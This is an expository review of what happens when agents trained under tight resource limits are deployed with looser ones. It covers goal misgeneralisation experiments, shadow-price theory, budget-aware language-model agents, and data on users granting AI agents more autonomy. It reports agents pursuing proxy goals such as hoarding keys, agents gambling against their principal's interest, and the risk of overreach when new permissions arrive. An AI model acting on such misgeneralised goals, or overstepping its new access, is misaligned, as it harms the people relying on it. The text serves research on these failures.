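# Scarcity in Training, Abundance in Deployment: What Happens When an Agent's Constraints Loosen

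## What it means for a constraint to loosen after training

An agent that learned to act under tight limits may later act under much looser ones. The agent might be a computer program given a longer task than any it practised on, an animal moved to a richer habitat, or a person who grew up poor and comes into money. In each case, the agent may make good use of what it now has, act as if the old limits still held, or do something nobody predicted because the limits had always prevented it.

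### Policies, rewards and shifts

A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate some useful terms from machine learning. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, such as heading for the dock when the battery drops below 20%. Reward is the score its makers want it to maximise, say one point per square metre of clean floor. Training is the period in which reward changes the policy, perhaps over thousands of simulated flats. Deployment starts when a customer switches on the finished machine at home. If every simulated flat was on one level and the customer's house has stairs, the machine faces a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations it trained on and those it later meets.

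When conditions shift after training, an agent can stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agents still dodged obstacles fairly well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They had learned to pursue a proxy, something that coincided with reward in training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit in new situations of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from ordinary incompetence, where the agent gets stuck or dies. It was also surprisingly easy to reduce, since placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training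 levels helped greatly.

In CoinRun, though, the coin moved but nothing became more plentiful. In another experiment in the same paper, keys are scarce in training and common afterwards. A loosened constraint is a more specific kind of shift because it only adds to what the agent can do. If nothing else about the task has changed, an agent that repeats its old routine should do about as well as before. The risks are that the agent misses an improvement or finds a new way to do damage.

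### What can be scarce

Scarcity here means a binding constraint, one that changes what the agent does. Suppose the vacuum trained with a battery that lasts twenty minutes. In a flat that takes forty minutes to clean, the limit binds because the vacuum has to choose which rooms to skip, and it would choose differently with more charge. In a flat that takes fifteen minutes, the limit changes nothing, and the last five minutes are slack, the part of a resource left over once the agent has done the best it can with it. Economists call the gain from one more unit of a resource its shadow price, which is zero when there is slack. Removing a limit that never bound should leave behaviour alone, so if behaviour changes, the explanation probably lies elsewhere.

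Food, money and battery charge are consumable. What the agent uses now it cannot use later, so scarcity rewards thrift, and sometimes hoarding.

Time and computation are different because an agent can rarely save unused time or computation for the next task. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, face several such limits at once. Their context window limits how much text they can take into account at one time, and developers usually also set a budget, which caps the tokens (short chunks of text), steps, tool calls, time or money a model may use on a task. An agent that has always worked under such a cap has reason to hurry and to stop early.

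Another category is opportunities, meaning the actions open to the agent. A password or a new tool does not run out with use. An agent that never had it in training has no thrifty habit to unlearn, but it also has no experience to go on, because training can neither reward nor punish an action the agent cannot take. The categories overlap somewhat. More money, for instance, is more of a consumable, but it also lets a poor person do things they could not do at all before.

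### What an agent may do with more

Carry-over is behaviour suited to scarcity that continues when resources are plentiful. For example, a grandmother who lived through rationing may still fill a cupboard with tins. Some developers use the term "context anxiety" for models that hurry to finish as if they were about to run out of context.

Underuse means leaving new resources unused when using them would help. For example, a student who practised on one-hour papers might leave a three-hour exam after an hour with mistakes uncorrected. This is also carry-over, and the two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone who overeats at every buffet because food used to be scarce shows carry-over without underuse. An agent that leaves resources untouched only because nobody told it they were there shows underuse without carry-over.

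Overreach is harmful or unintended behaviour that appears only because the agent can now do more. A dog that chases anything that moves is no trouble in a fenced garden, but the fence hides the habit without curing it. If someone leaves the gate open next to a field of sheep, the same habit becomes a serious problem.

These are all hard to diagnose from behaviour alone. Keeping tins in the cupboard is sensible if the shortage may come back, and leaving an exam early is fine if the answers are right. An observer can call a behaviour carry-over or underuse only if they know that the abundance is real and that using it would have helped.

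The agent may well simply adapt and make use of the extra resources, as some AI systems do. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small open language model, Qwen3-14B, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. Each training attempt could last at most 50 turns and 32,000 tokens. They then raised the limits to 100 turns and 61,000 tokens, with no further training. The share of tasks completed rose from 79.5% to 83.2% on the standard test, and from 54.6% to 66.1% on a harder one that includes apps the model had never seen. Most of the improvement came on the hardest tasks and the unfamiliar apps, as one would expect if the 50-turn limit had been binding only there.

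The result is encouraging, but the scarcity was mild. Pu and colleagues made the training budget large enough for successful attempts at hard tasks, so training gave the model little incentive to skimp on turns. A rising score also doesn't rule out that the model underused the extra turns. The proper comparison would be with a model trained at 100 turns from the start, which might have done better still.

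Telling the agent its budget may help. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that learn to plan around a stated number of steps. On harder AppWorld tasks with unseen apps, a 9-billion-parameter model kept improving as the stated budget rose past 29 steps, the largest it had in training.

### Why AI systems meet this shift so often

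*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The language model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and limits. Editing the harness takes minutes and does not alter the model, so the limits can change long after training ends.

One reason to keep constraints tight in training is to save computation. The model usually attempts each task many times so that the attempts can be compared. In the AppWorld experiment, every update of the model drew on 2,880 attempts, 32 at each of 90 tasks, and each extra turn adds running time across all of them. Long attempts also have more chances to crash or be cut off before they can be scored. Pu and colleagues call training at long budgets "costly and hard" for these reasons. Raising the limit after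 training takes little computation by comparison.

Safety is the other reason, and it mostly concerns opportunities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company isolated its training and testing environments more strongly from the internet and reduced standing privileges. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported that the company's most advanced models now train on a stored version of the web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containment in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during research, then close monitoring while staff use the model, then protections against misuse and misbehaviour once the public has it. These precautions seem sensible, but they also mean that a model may first get some kinds of access after most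 of its training is over.

Constraints loosen further in deployment, and users do much of the loosening. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that this growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users also seem to have been giving existing models more autonomy.

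Deployment relaxes some limits for some users but seldom removes them all. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, and the figure for the longest stretches fell back somewhat after mid-January. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had partly replaced one form of supervision with another. On Anthropic's wider developer platform, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard.

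### Selection, reinforcement and learning on the job

Scarcity can shape an agent through more than one process, and comparisons between software, animals and people are misleading when they ignore which process was involved.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) distinguishes natural selection, which changes how common each strategy is in a population, from reinforcement learning, which changes how likely one agent is to take each action. Selection works over generations because some animals leave more offspring than others; no individual animal changes. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and adjusts to the rewards or punishments that follow. The equations for both look much alike.

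Within-lifetime learning is a change in behaviour that comes from an individual's own experience. Reinforcement learning is one form of it, and in a rat or a person it never stops. A language model's reinforcement learning usually happens before release, and developers then freeze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In this respect, training is to a deployed model roughly what evolution is to a newborn animal. After release, the model can learn only from the text in front of it or from notes it keeps. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies frozen agents that draw on stored experience and instructions in this way. However, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best models tested could not reliably use new patterns introduced in the prompt.

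In a simulation of foraging animals, *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017) compares "reactive" agents, whose genes fix their behaviour for life, with agents that adjust by reinforcement learning. The study is about how foragers come to specialise in different foods, but if both kinds were moved to a place with far more food, the learners could change their behaviour within a lifetime, while the reactive agents would carry on as before until selection replaced them. Real animals combine inherited and learned behaviour. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) points out that much of evolutionary biology assumes animals inherit their best strategies, although many depend heavily on learning. So a hoarding habit that persists when food is plentiful may be inherited, or the animal may have learned it during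 an earlier shortage.

One of these processes can also run inside another. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes how slow learning, over generations or a long training run, can produce an agent that learns fast. A species that has lived through both feast and famine may well have evolved to tell them apart, and a model trained on many different budgets may learn to check which one it has.

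Scholars disagree about how deep the likeness between selection and learning goes. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, reviews the positions. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that both are instances of one causal principle, selection by consequences. McDowell treats them as a single process that looks the same at every scale. Burgos finds the analogy misleading, because natural selection produced the mechanisms of learning in the first place. Borgstede's own model links the two mathematically. In simplified notation:

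*w* Δ*b* = *β* Cov(*p*, *b*) + *δ*

*b* is how an animal divides its time among activities, Δ*b* is the change in that division, and *w* is the animal's fitness, which here means its chance of survival. The proxy *p* is an event that predicts fitness, such as finding sugar. Cov(*p*, *b*) measures how much the proxy and the behaviour vary together in the animal's own experience, *β* measures how strongly the proxy predicts fitness across the population, and *δ* is everything else.

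An agent that can learn may still adapt badly to abundance. An animal can quickly learn where to find sugar, but it finds sugar rewarding because sugar was associated with survival in the conditions that shaped its species. If sugar becomes so common that eating more does harm, learning may still steer the animal towards it, and faster learning will only get it there sooner. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about people, who care more about proxies such as food and love than about the number of their descendants.

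### A proposed category

Loosened constraints are not an established subject of research. Grouping these cases together is a proposal and may turn out to be a poor one.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation is a natural category because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. By that standard, loosened constraints have some claim to be a natural category too, since the old options all remain available and there was a definite reason for training to favour thrift or haste. The claim is weaker for overreach, because an agent that does harm with a new permission may have had a bad goal all along, and goal misgeneralisation already covers many such cases.

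Existing classifications also don't group loosened constraints together. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) sorts the shifts that tool-using agents face into changes in user requests, available actions, feedback, and the whole domain. A new tool is a change in available actions, but a longer time limit has no obvious place in the scheme, even though both give an agent more than it had in training.

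Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies with other aims. Pu and colleagues wanted to show that simple training methods can compete with elaborate ones, and Anthropic wanted to know how customers use its products. A direct test would train otherwise identical agents under different limits, including one group with ample resources from the start, and then lift the limits for all of them. Without that group, it is hard to tell a habit learned under scarcity from a weakness the agent would have had anyway.

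## What optimisation theory predicts

To judge whether an agent has adapted well to looser limits, we need to know what the best possible agent would do with the extra resources. Optimisation theory gives an exact solution in simple cases. It also explains how an agent that learned perfectly under scarcity can go wrong once the scarcity ends.

### Turning a budget into a price

An agent on a budget has to pick, from all the policies π open to it, the one that earns the highest expected reward *J*(π) while keeping its expected cost *C*(π) within the budget *b*. Mathematicians usually solve such problems by swapping the limit for a price. The agent may spend what it likes, but it pays λ for every unit above the budget and gets λ back for every unit it leaves unspent:

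*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ (*C*(π) − *b*)

This expression is the Lagrangian. If λ is too low, the policy that maximises it overspends, and if λ is too high, the policy is too stingy. The value in between that solves the original problem is the shadow price. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, show that it equals the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit loosens. They also derive a condition called complementary slackness, which holds at the best policy:

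λ (*C*(π) − *b*) = 0

One of the two factors has to be zero, so either the agent uses its whole budget or the shadow price is zero. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) applies this to agents that act step by step. If even the most expensive policy costs less than the budget, the shadow price is always zero and the budget has no effect on which policy is best.

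Boyd and Vandenberghe also prove a bound for problems that the pricing method solves exactly. If the budget grows by *u*, the best result improves by at most λ*u*. The shadow price λ therefore tends to overestimate the gain from a large increase, since each extra unit usually adds less than the last. The best result can't get worse, because every policy that fit the old budget also fits the larger one.

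None of this depends on smooth curves. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that Lagrange multipliers work for any quantity and any set of choices, including whole-number quantities such as tool calls. The method doesn't always find a solution, but any solution it finds is a true one.

### How a thrifty agent stops too early

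Suppose an agent is searching for a fact, and each tool call has a 20% chance of finding it. The agent can't tell whether it has the right answer until someone checks its final report, so it has to decide how many calls to make. Its chance of success after *n* calls is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so each call adds less than the one before.

| Calls made | Chance of success | Added by the last call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.200 |
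| 7 | 79% | 0.052 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.042 |
| 17 | 98% | 0.0056 |
| 18 | 98% | 0.0045 |

The best agent keeps making calls as long as the next one adds more than it costs. Say success is worth 1 and the developers charge 0.05 per call in training. The seventh call is just worth making and the eighth isn't, so the agent learns to stop after seven, with 79% success. In deployment, calls turn out to cost only 0.005 each, so the best stopping point is now 17 calls, with 98% success.

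An agent that still behaves as if calls cost 0.05 will stop after seven calls. After paying for them, it earns about 0.76 per task, when it could have earned 0.89. Its only mistake is using the old price. Its reasoning and goal are sound, and it would get full marks on a test at the training price.

In this example at least, carrying extravagance into scarcity is more harmful than carrying thrift into abundance. An agent that learned to make 17 calls when the penalty per call was low, and still makes 17 when the penalty is 0.05, nets 0.13 instead of 0.44.

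In the same example, suppose the price stays at 0.005 but the agent is also limited to ten calls. An eleventh call would add 0.021 and cost 0.005, so the cap has a shadow price of about 0.016. If the cap rises to 20, the agent stops at 17 calls. The cap is then slack, with three calls unused, and its shadow price is zero. Raising the cap gains the agent about 0.05 in total, compared with the 0.16 predicted by multiplying the starting shadow price by ten extra calls.

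### Reading the budget or absorbing a price

Whether an agent makes this mistake depends largely on how developers included the budget in its training. If they subtract a fixed penalty per call from the reward but leave the penalty out of the agent's input, the agent learns a habit, such as stopping after about seven calls. They can instead state the remaining budget in the input and vary it between tasks, so that the agent learns a different behaviour for each level.

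This second approach adds the remaining budget to the state, which is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose an action. Each action reduces the budget by the amount it uses. Carrara, Leurent and colleagues (2019) built policies of this type in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the remaining budget to rule out actions that risk exceeding it. Reinke (2020), in *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, notes that learned behaviours are usually fixed to one task and offers two algorithms that adjust to a new time limit without retraining.

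An agent that can't see its limit can't solve some problems. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small game in which the agent earns a point for jumping but then loses a point for every step it spends where it lands. The best play is to jump on the last step. An agent that can see the remaining time learns to do this, but one that can't does best by never jumping. In another of the paper's games, a driver stuck in a queue of cars can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash. Agents that saw the remaining time overtook when they needed to, while the others settled into fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that differed from one training run to the next.

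Seeing the time limit only helps if the run actually ends there, though. Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated hopping robot to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. It learned to throw itself forward at the end, so it would be on the floor if the run continued.

A third option is to let the price itself move while the agent works. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that no fixed price can handle. A patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as it can in between. If one region pays more, the agent neglects the other, and if they pay the same, it has no reason to divide its time properly. Their solution is to train the agent to act well at many different prices, then keep adjusting the price during deployment. For a spending limit, the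 rule would be:

new price = max(0, old price + step size × (spending − budget))

If the budget grows, the agent underspends, and the price falls until the agent uses the new allowance or the price reaches zero. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent following their method meets its requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward, even though the price may never settle. But the agent must have practised at low prices, which scarcity in training prevents.

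### When scarcity hides the goal

The agent with the tool calls wants the right thing at the wrong price. Scarcity can also leave an agent wanting the wrong thing.

Suppose an agent gets one point for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. With *k* keys and *c* chests, the most it can earn is min(*k*, *c*), the smaller of the two numbers. If *k* never exceeds *c* in training, min(*k*, *c*) always equals *k*. A level with three keys and six chests is then worth three points under both the true reward and the mistaken rule "more keys are better". The two differ only when there are more keys than chests. With six keys and three chests, the true reward is three points, but the mistaken rule gives six.

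More training under scarcity cannot settle which rule is right, because the training data are equally likely under both. The outcome then depends on which rule is easier for the agent to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback, and their own agents, trained with scarce keys, later collected keys they had no use for. They compare the difficulty to a known one in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour and find that several answers fit.

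The shadow price of a key is one point while there are chests left to open, and zero once they have run out. An agent that has learned "more keys are better" has mistaken a shadow price of one for a goal. Telling the agent how many keys there are wouldn't necessarily help, because if it values keys for themselves, it will treat a plentiful supply as a good outcome.

In the keys example, the scarcity itself produces the match between proxy and reward. With the coin that always sat at the end of the level, the match was an unlucky coincidence, since the researchers could have put the coin elsewhere without making the game any easier. Whatever is the bottleneck in training will look valuable in its own right, and this may apply to money or computing power as much as to keys.

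### Why old data cannot stand in for abundance

When training and deployment differ, developers often use importance weighting, which weights each training example by the frequency of its kind in deployment divided by its frequency in training. If levels with plenty of keys make up 10% of training and 50% of deployment, each of them counts five times.

If such levels never occurred in training, there is nothing to multiply. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. When training covers every kind of case that occurs later, the weighted training error equals the true error. When it doesn't, the weighted error is always too low, because it leaves out the classifier's mistakes on the kinds of cases it never saw. A developer who minimises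 the weighted error may therefore be optimising the wrong quantity while seeing a reassuringly low error.

Failure isn't certain, though. Fang and colleagues tested a classifier on points scattered over four squares after training it almost entirely on the two left-hand ones. Weighting worked well with one arrangement of the labels, because the boundary learned on the left happened to be correct on the right too, but it failed completely with another. Their remedy worked for both arrangements, but it needed a labelled example from each right-hand square. For an agent, that would mean some experience of abundance.

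A very small amount of such experience may not be enough for reweighting either. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training episodes are rich, but half of deployment episodes are. Each rich training episode then gets a weight of 500 and each poor one about 0.5. The standard formula for effective sample size makes the 10,000 episodes equivalent to about 40 equally weighted ones, so the result depends heavily on what happened in the ten rich episodes. *Mandoline* (2021) reports a synthetic experiment of this sort, in which reweighting with very little overlap between the two distributions gave a worse estimate than ignoring the shift.

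Collecting new experience differs from reweighting old experience, and a small amount can be enough. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels helped the CoinRun agents a lot because they trained on those levels and could explore them. The theorems also concern classifiers trained on a fixed set of examples, whereas an agent's choices affect which situations it encounters. They show that good extrapolation is not guaranteed, but they don't predict how well a given agent will extrapolate.

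### Agents that can go broke

So far, running short has only limited what the agent can do. In many real situations it also forces the agent to stop, as bankruptcy does for a firm. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies this with a "survival bandit", a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between gambles and has to stop when its budget reaches zero. Gains add to the budget and losses reduce it, but the agent can never lose more than it has, so with a budget of *b*, a reward of *R* counts as max(−*b*, *R*).

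They illustrate it with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. When goodwill runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can reply in three ways.

| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average for an agent with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

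The moderate answer has the best true average. But an agent with 10 points of goodwill and one reply left will choose the very detailed answer, because it can lose only 10 points even if the true loss is 100. If goodwill is low but many replies remain, the agent becomes cautious and asks for more detail, building up goodwill a point at a time, since ending the conversation would forfeit everything it could have earned later. With enough goodwill, it gives the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget always behaves this way, and that the budget it needs shrinks as the end approaches. Biologists have a related prediction for foraging animals, called the energy-budget rule.

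If the person the agent works for, called the principal in economics, has to bear the whole loss, the principal wants the moderate answer while the agent prefers to gamble. Harsher punishment doesn't fix this, because an agent with 10 points treats a penalty of 1,000 as a loss of 10, just as it does a penalty of 100. Changing the rewards is sure to work only if there is an alternative whose possible results don't overlap with those of the harmful action. The principal can therefore make asking for more detail more attractive, but this approach isn't sure to work for the moderate answer, which, like the gamble, can end with a satisfied user.

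In this model, loosening an agent's limits can make it less dangerous. An agent with 100 points of goodwill bears every loss in full, so its interests match the principal's again. This holds only if the agent notices its new budget. An agent that had absorbed the gambling habit from short, tense conversations would average 4.5 points a reply in long, relaxed ones, and one that had absorbed the timid habit would average only 1. These figures follow from the table, but the model itself does not include habits or learning. It assumes one resource, known odds and perfectly rational agents.

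Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a version on five language models. Each model started with $1 and chose between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a gold coin that won or lost $10 with equal chances. With three rounds to play, gold is the better first choice, with an expected final total of $6.88 against $6.50 for silver. All three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold, and the two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds, all five correctly chose silver. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models chose silver even in the three-round game. The researchers used only a handful of prompts and don't treat the results as statistical evidence. Gemini also reached the right answer in the ten-round game despite leaving out of its working the fact that losses stop at zero. Still, the test makes it plausible that a capable model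 can pick up these incentives from a plain description.

### Is this a distinct kind of shift?

Loosening a constraint can't make the best achievable result worse, and the shadow price limits how much that result can improve. Most other distribution shifts can go in any direction. When a self-driving car moves from sun to snow or from Arizona to Mumbai, no general rule connects the change to the mistakes that follow. A constraint is also often a single number, such as steps or dollars, so researchers can plot performance against it and see where an agent stops improving.

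Gaps in an agent's training experience will also tend to involve abundance rather than scarcity, an asymmetry that ordinary distribution shifts don't have. A developer who can afford 1,000 steps per attempt can save money by limiting the agent to ten, but can't cheaply give it 100,000, let alone unlimited resources.

One objection is that this may all be ordinary covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs while the right response to each input stays the same. If the budget is part of the input, a large budget is just an unfamiliar value of one variable. This fits a category Fang and colleagues already describe, in which deployment covers a wider range than training. The standard remedy would be to train the agent on a wide range of budgets.

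The best evidence for that cure comes from *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Lamb and colleagues. They trained small Qwen3.5 models on six different budgets and stated the total and remaining budget at every turn. The models that lost reward for going over budget learned to ration what they had. With only 10 turns, they made about 1.9 calls to the simulated apps per turn, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. They also adapted to budgets between and beyond the six used in training, and to ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks they had never trained on.

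The budget messages alone didn't produce this. Models that saw the same messages but earned reward only for completing tasks used about as many turns whatever the stated budget was. In Lamb and colleagues' tests, the textbook method, which learns a separate Lagrangian penalty for each budget from how often the agent exceeds it, fell an average of 7.5 percentage points short of the best method. Rewarding only success within the budget fell 3.3 points short, and a penalty that also took account of the size of the overrun fell 2.9 points short. The training budgets were also fairly close together, so success at 36 turns, slightly above the largest of them, is little evidence of success at 3,000.

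Pardo and colleagues wanted a hopping robot to keep going indefinitely, but trained it in episodes of only 200 steps. When an episode reached its time limit, the agent added an estimate of the reward it would have earned if the episode had continued, instead of treating the cut-off as the end. The robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. This seriously weakens the claim that developers can't easily simulate unlimited means, at least for time.

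It worked, however, because hopping is repetitive. Step 150,000 is much like step 150, so the robot met nothing new. A programming agent on its five-hundredth turn may face a sprawling codebase and a long trail of its own earlier decisions, neither of which it would have seen in 20-turn attempts. A budget variable also can't describe a new password or tool. An agent either has one or doesn't, so there are no intermediate settings to practise on.

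The objection therefore seems right where more of a resource changes little except a number, and much weaker where abundance leads to new kinds of situations. Even in the simple cases, the category would be worth keeping if it predicted mistakes that covariate shift in general doesn't. It does this for spending, where agents trained under scarcity should stop too early and overvalue whatever used to be scarce. A study that found the opposite would count against the category. Risk is harder to predict because, in the survival model, scarcity produces gamblers when time is short and cautious agents when it is long. Someone who knows only that an agent trained on a tight budget can't predict which it will be.

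## Experiments with game-playing agents

Simple games are a good place to test these predictions because researchers can control exactly how many resources an agent has during training and afterwards. However, few experiments isolate the effect of moving an agent from scarcity to abundance. Some change something else at the same time. Others train different agents in scarce and abundant environments and never swap them, or let every agent practise in both.

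### Keys and chests

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a maze game in which an agent picks up keys and uses them to open chests. Any key opens any chest, each key works once, and only opening a chest earns reward. He suggested training the agent in mazes where chests far outnumber keys. The agent would find chests almost everywhere, so it could do well by chasing keys and hardly looking for chests. Moving it to a maze with many keys and few chests would show whether it had learned that strategy.

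Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from one in Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. They trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. These detours delayed its reward, which the training method values less the later it arrives.

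The agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect keys it was already carrying, while a chest stood unopened. The game displays these keys in the top right-hand corner of the screen, and the agent had no memory, so it chose each move from the current image alone. In training it presumably seldom carried many keys at once, so a long row of them would have been unfamiliar.

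Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent collects keys partly because they are a denser signal than chests. The agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, so keys give earlier and more frequent signs of progress, and in training nearly every key led to a reward. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it doesn't fit very well with the agent's pursuit of the keys in the corner, which it already had. An agent that wanted to own keys would have no reason to pursue those, so the behavior looks more like a reflex to move towards anything key-shaped.

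The evidence is also largely qualitative. The only measurement is average reward, which was much lower in the key-rich mazes than in training. Even an agent with the right goal might earn less there, since it would have further to walk between chests. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one that collects keys optimally and one that opens chests optimally, but the published results include neither that comparison nor a count of surplus keys.

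### A rebuilt version with a comparison group

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) provides better measurements, using a version of the game rebuilt on a small grid. Key-poor levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and key-rich levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Some agents trained only on key-poor levels, some only on key-rich levels, and the rest on mixtures of the two. All of them then took the same test on key-rich levels.

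This is close to the direct test of loosened constraints that has been missing so far. The agents that trained on key-rich levels from the start show how much reward was realistically available. The agents that had seen few or no such levels earned less, but they still scored well under a rule that rewards keys as well as chests. They had kept their skill at getting around the maze and were using it to fetch keys they didn't need.

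Neither version of the game is a pure loosening, however, because chests become scarce at the same moment as keys become plentiful.

| Levels | Keys | Chests | Most chests the agent can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-poor | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Key-rich | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| A pure loosening | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent in the key-rich levels is no better off than before. Chests have replaced keys as the bottleneck, but the agent still acts as if keys were scarce. Neither team tried the setup in the last row, where a key-chasing agent might do very well because every key would still open a chest. The experiments therefore support the prediction that agents overvalue whatever used to be scarce, but they show harm only where something else has run short. Adding 20 keys to a maze with 10 chests would be a cleaner test.

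### How much practice with plenty is enough?

If the problem is that training never includes abundance, an obvious remedy is to include a little. The most encouraging evidence comes from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped greatly, and that larger shares helped further. They measured how often each agent reached the end of a level without the coin, and compared this with the rate for a hypothetical agent that couldn't see the coin and would hit it only by accident.

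Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training method. Agents that had seen the coin only in the last fifth of the level still learned to find it anywhere.

The 2% figure does not hold for every game. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the corner of a maze, they had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the mouse stopped relying on it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of keys and chests, the one game here that involves scarcity, agents kept making the mistake until about 10% of the training levels were key-rich. In another of their mazes, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough.

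A few key-rich levels may not be enough to correct a key-hoarding agent. Suppose the agent earns full reward in key-poor levels and half the possible reward in key-rich ones. If 1% of levels are key-rich, it averages 99.5% of the best possible score. Training is never perfect, and a loss of half a percent can easily go uncorrected. If 10% are key-rich, the average falls to 95%, and training is more likely to change the agent's behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose rewards are scaled between 0 and 1, and training gets within some margin of the best possible average. If the levels that reveal the wrong goal make up no more of the training than that margin, an agent that wholly pursues that goal can still score within the margin.

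Their own remedy is to look for the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. For a policy π in a level θ, the shortfall is called regret:

regret(π, θ) = max *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ)

Here *V*(π, θ) is the average reward that π earns in that level, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The hoarder has no regret in key-poor levels and a regret of 0.5 in key-rich ones, so a program that selects levels with high regret will keep returning it to the key-rich levels until it improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its score on any mixture of the available levels will be within the same margin of the best possible score.

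Someone has to work out the best possible reward in each level. When an exact algorithm did this, the most flexible of the methods worked even if only one level in 100,000 was key-rich. When the highest reward the agent had earned in the level was used instead, the same method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. With only three chests in a level, the agent rarely opened them by luck, so the estimate was too low and the agent's poor performance looked acceptable. This could be a serious problem for loosened constraints generally, because if an agent has never used abundant resources well, its past rewards won't show that it could have done better.

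Training with a longer time limit takes more compute, but moving a coin or adding keys does not. If a long episode uses ten times as much compute as a short one, making 2% of the episodes long adds 18% to the compute needed for training, and making 10% of them long adds 90%. If it uses a hundred times as much, making even 2% of them long roughly triples the total.

### Short games and long ones

Shah and colleagues also report an experiment in which the agent has more time in deployment than in training. In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a small grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one each time it collides with a monster without a shield. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain and then collect apples.

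Some agents trained on 25-step games and others on 100- or 200-step games, and then all of them played 200-step games. The agents trained on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step games. A 25-step game nearly always ends with monsters remaining, so "always prefer shields" works about as well as "prefer shields when there are monsters". In a longer game, an agent trained on 25-step games often destroys every monster with many steps left. This situation is unfamiliar from training, and the agent keeps collecting shields.

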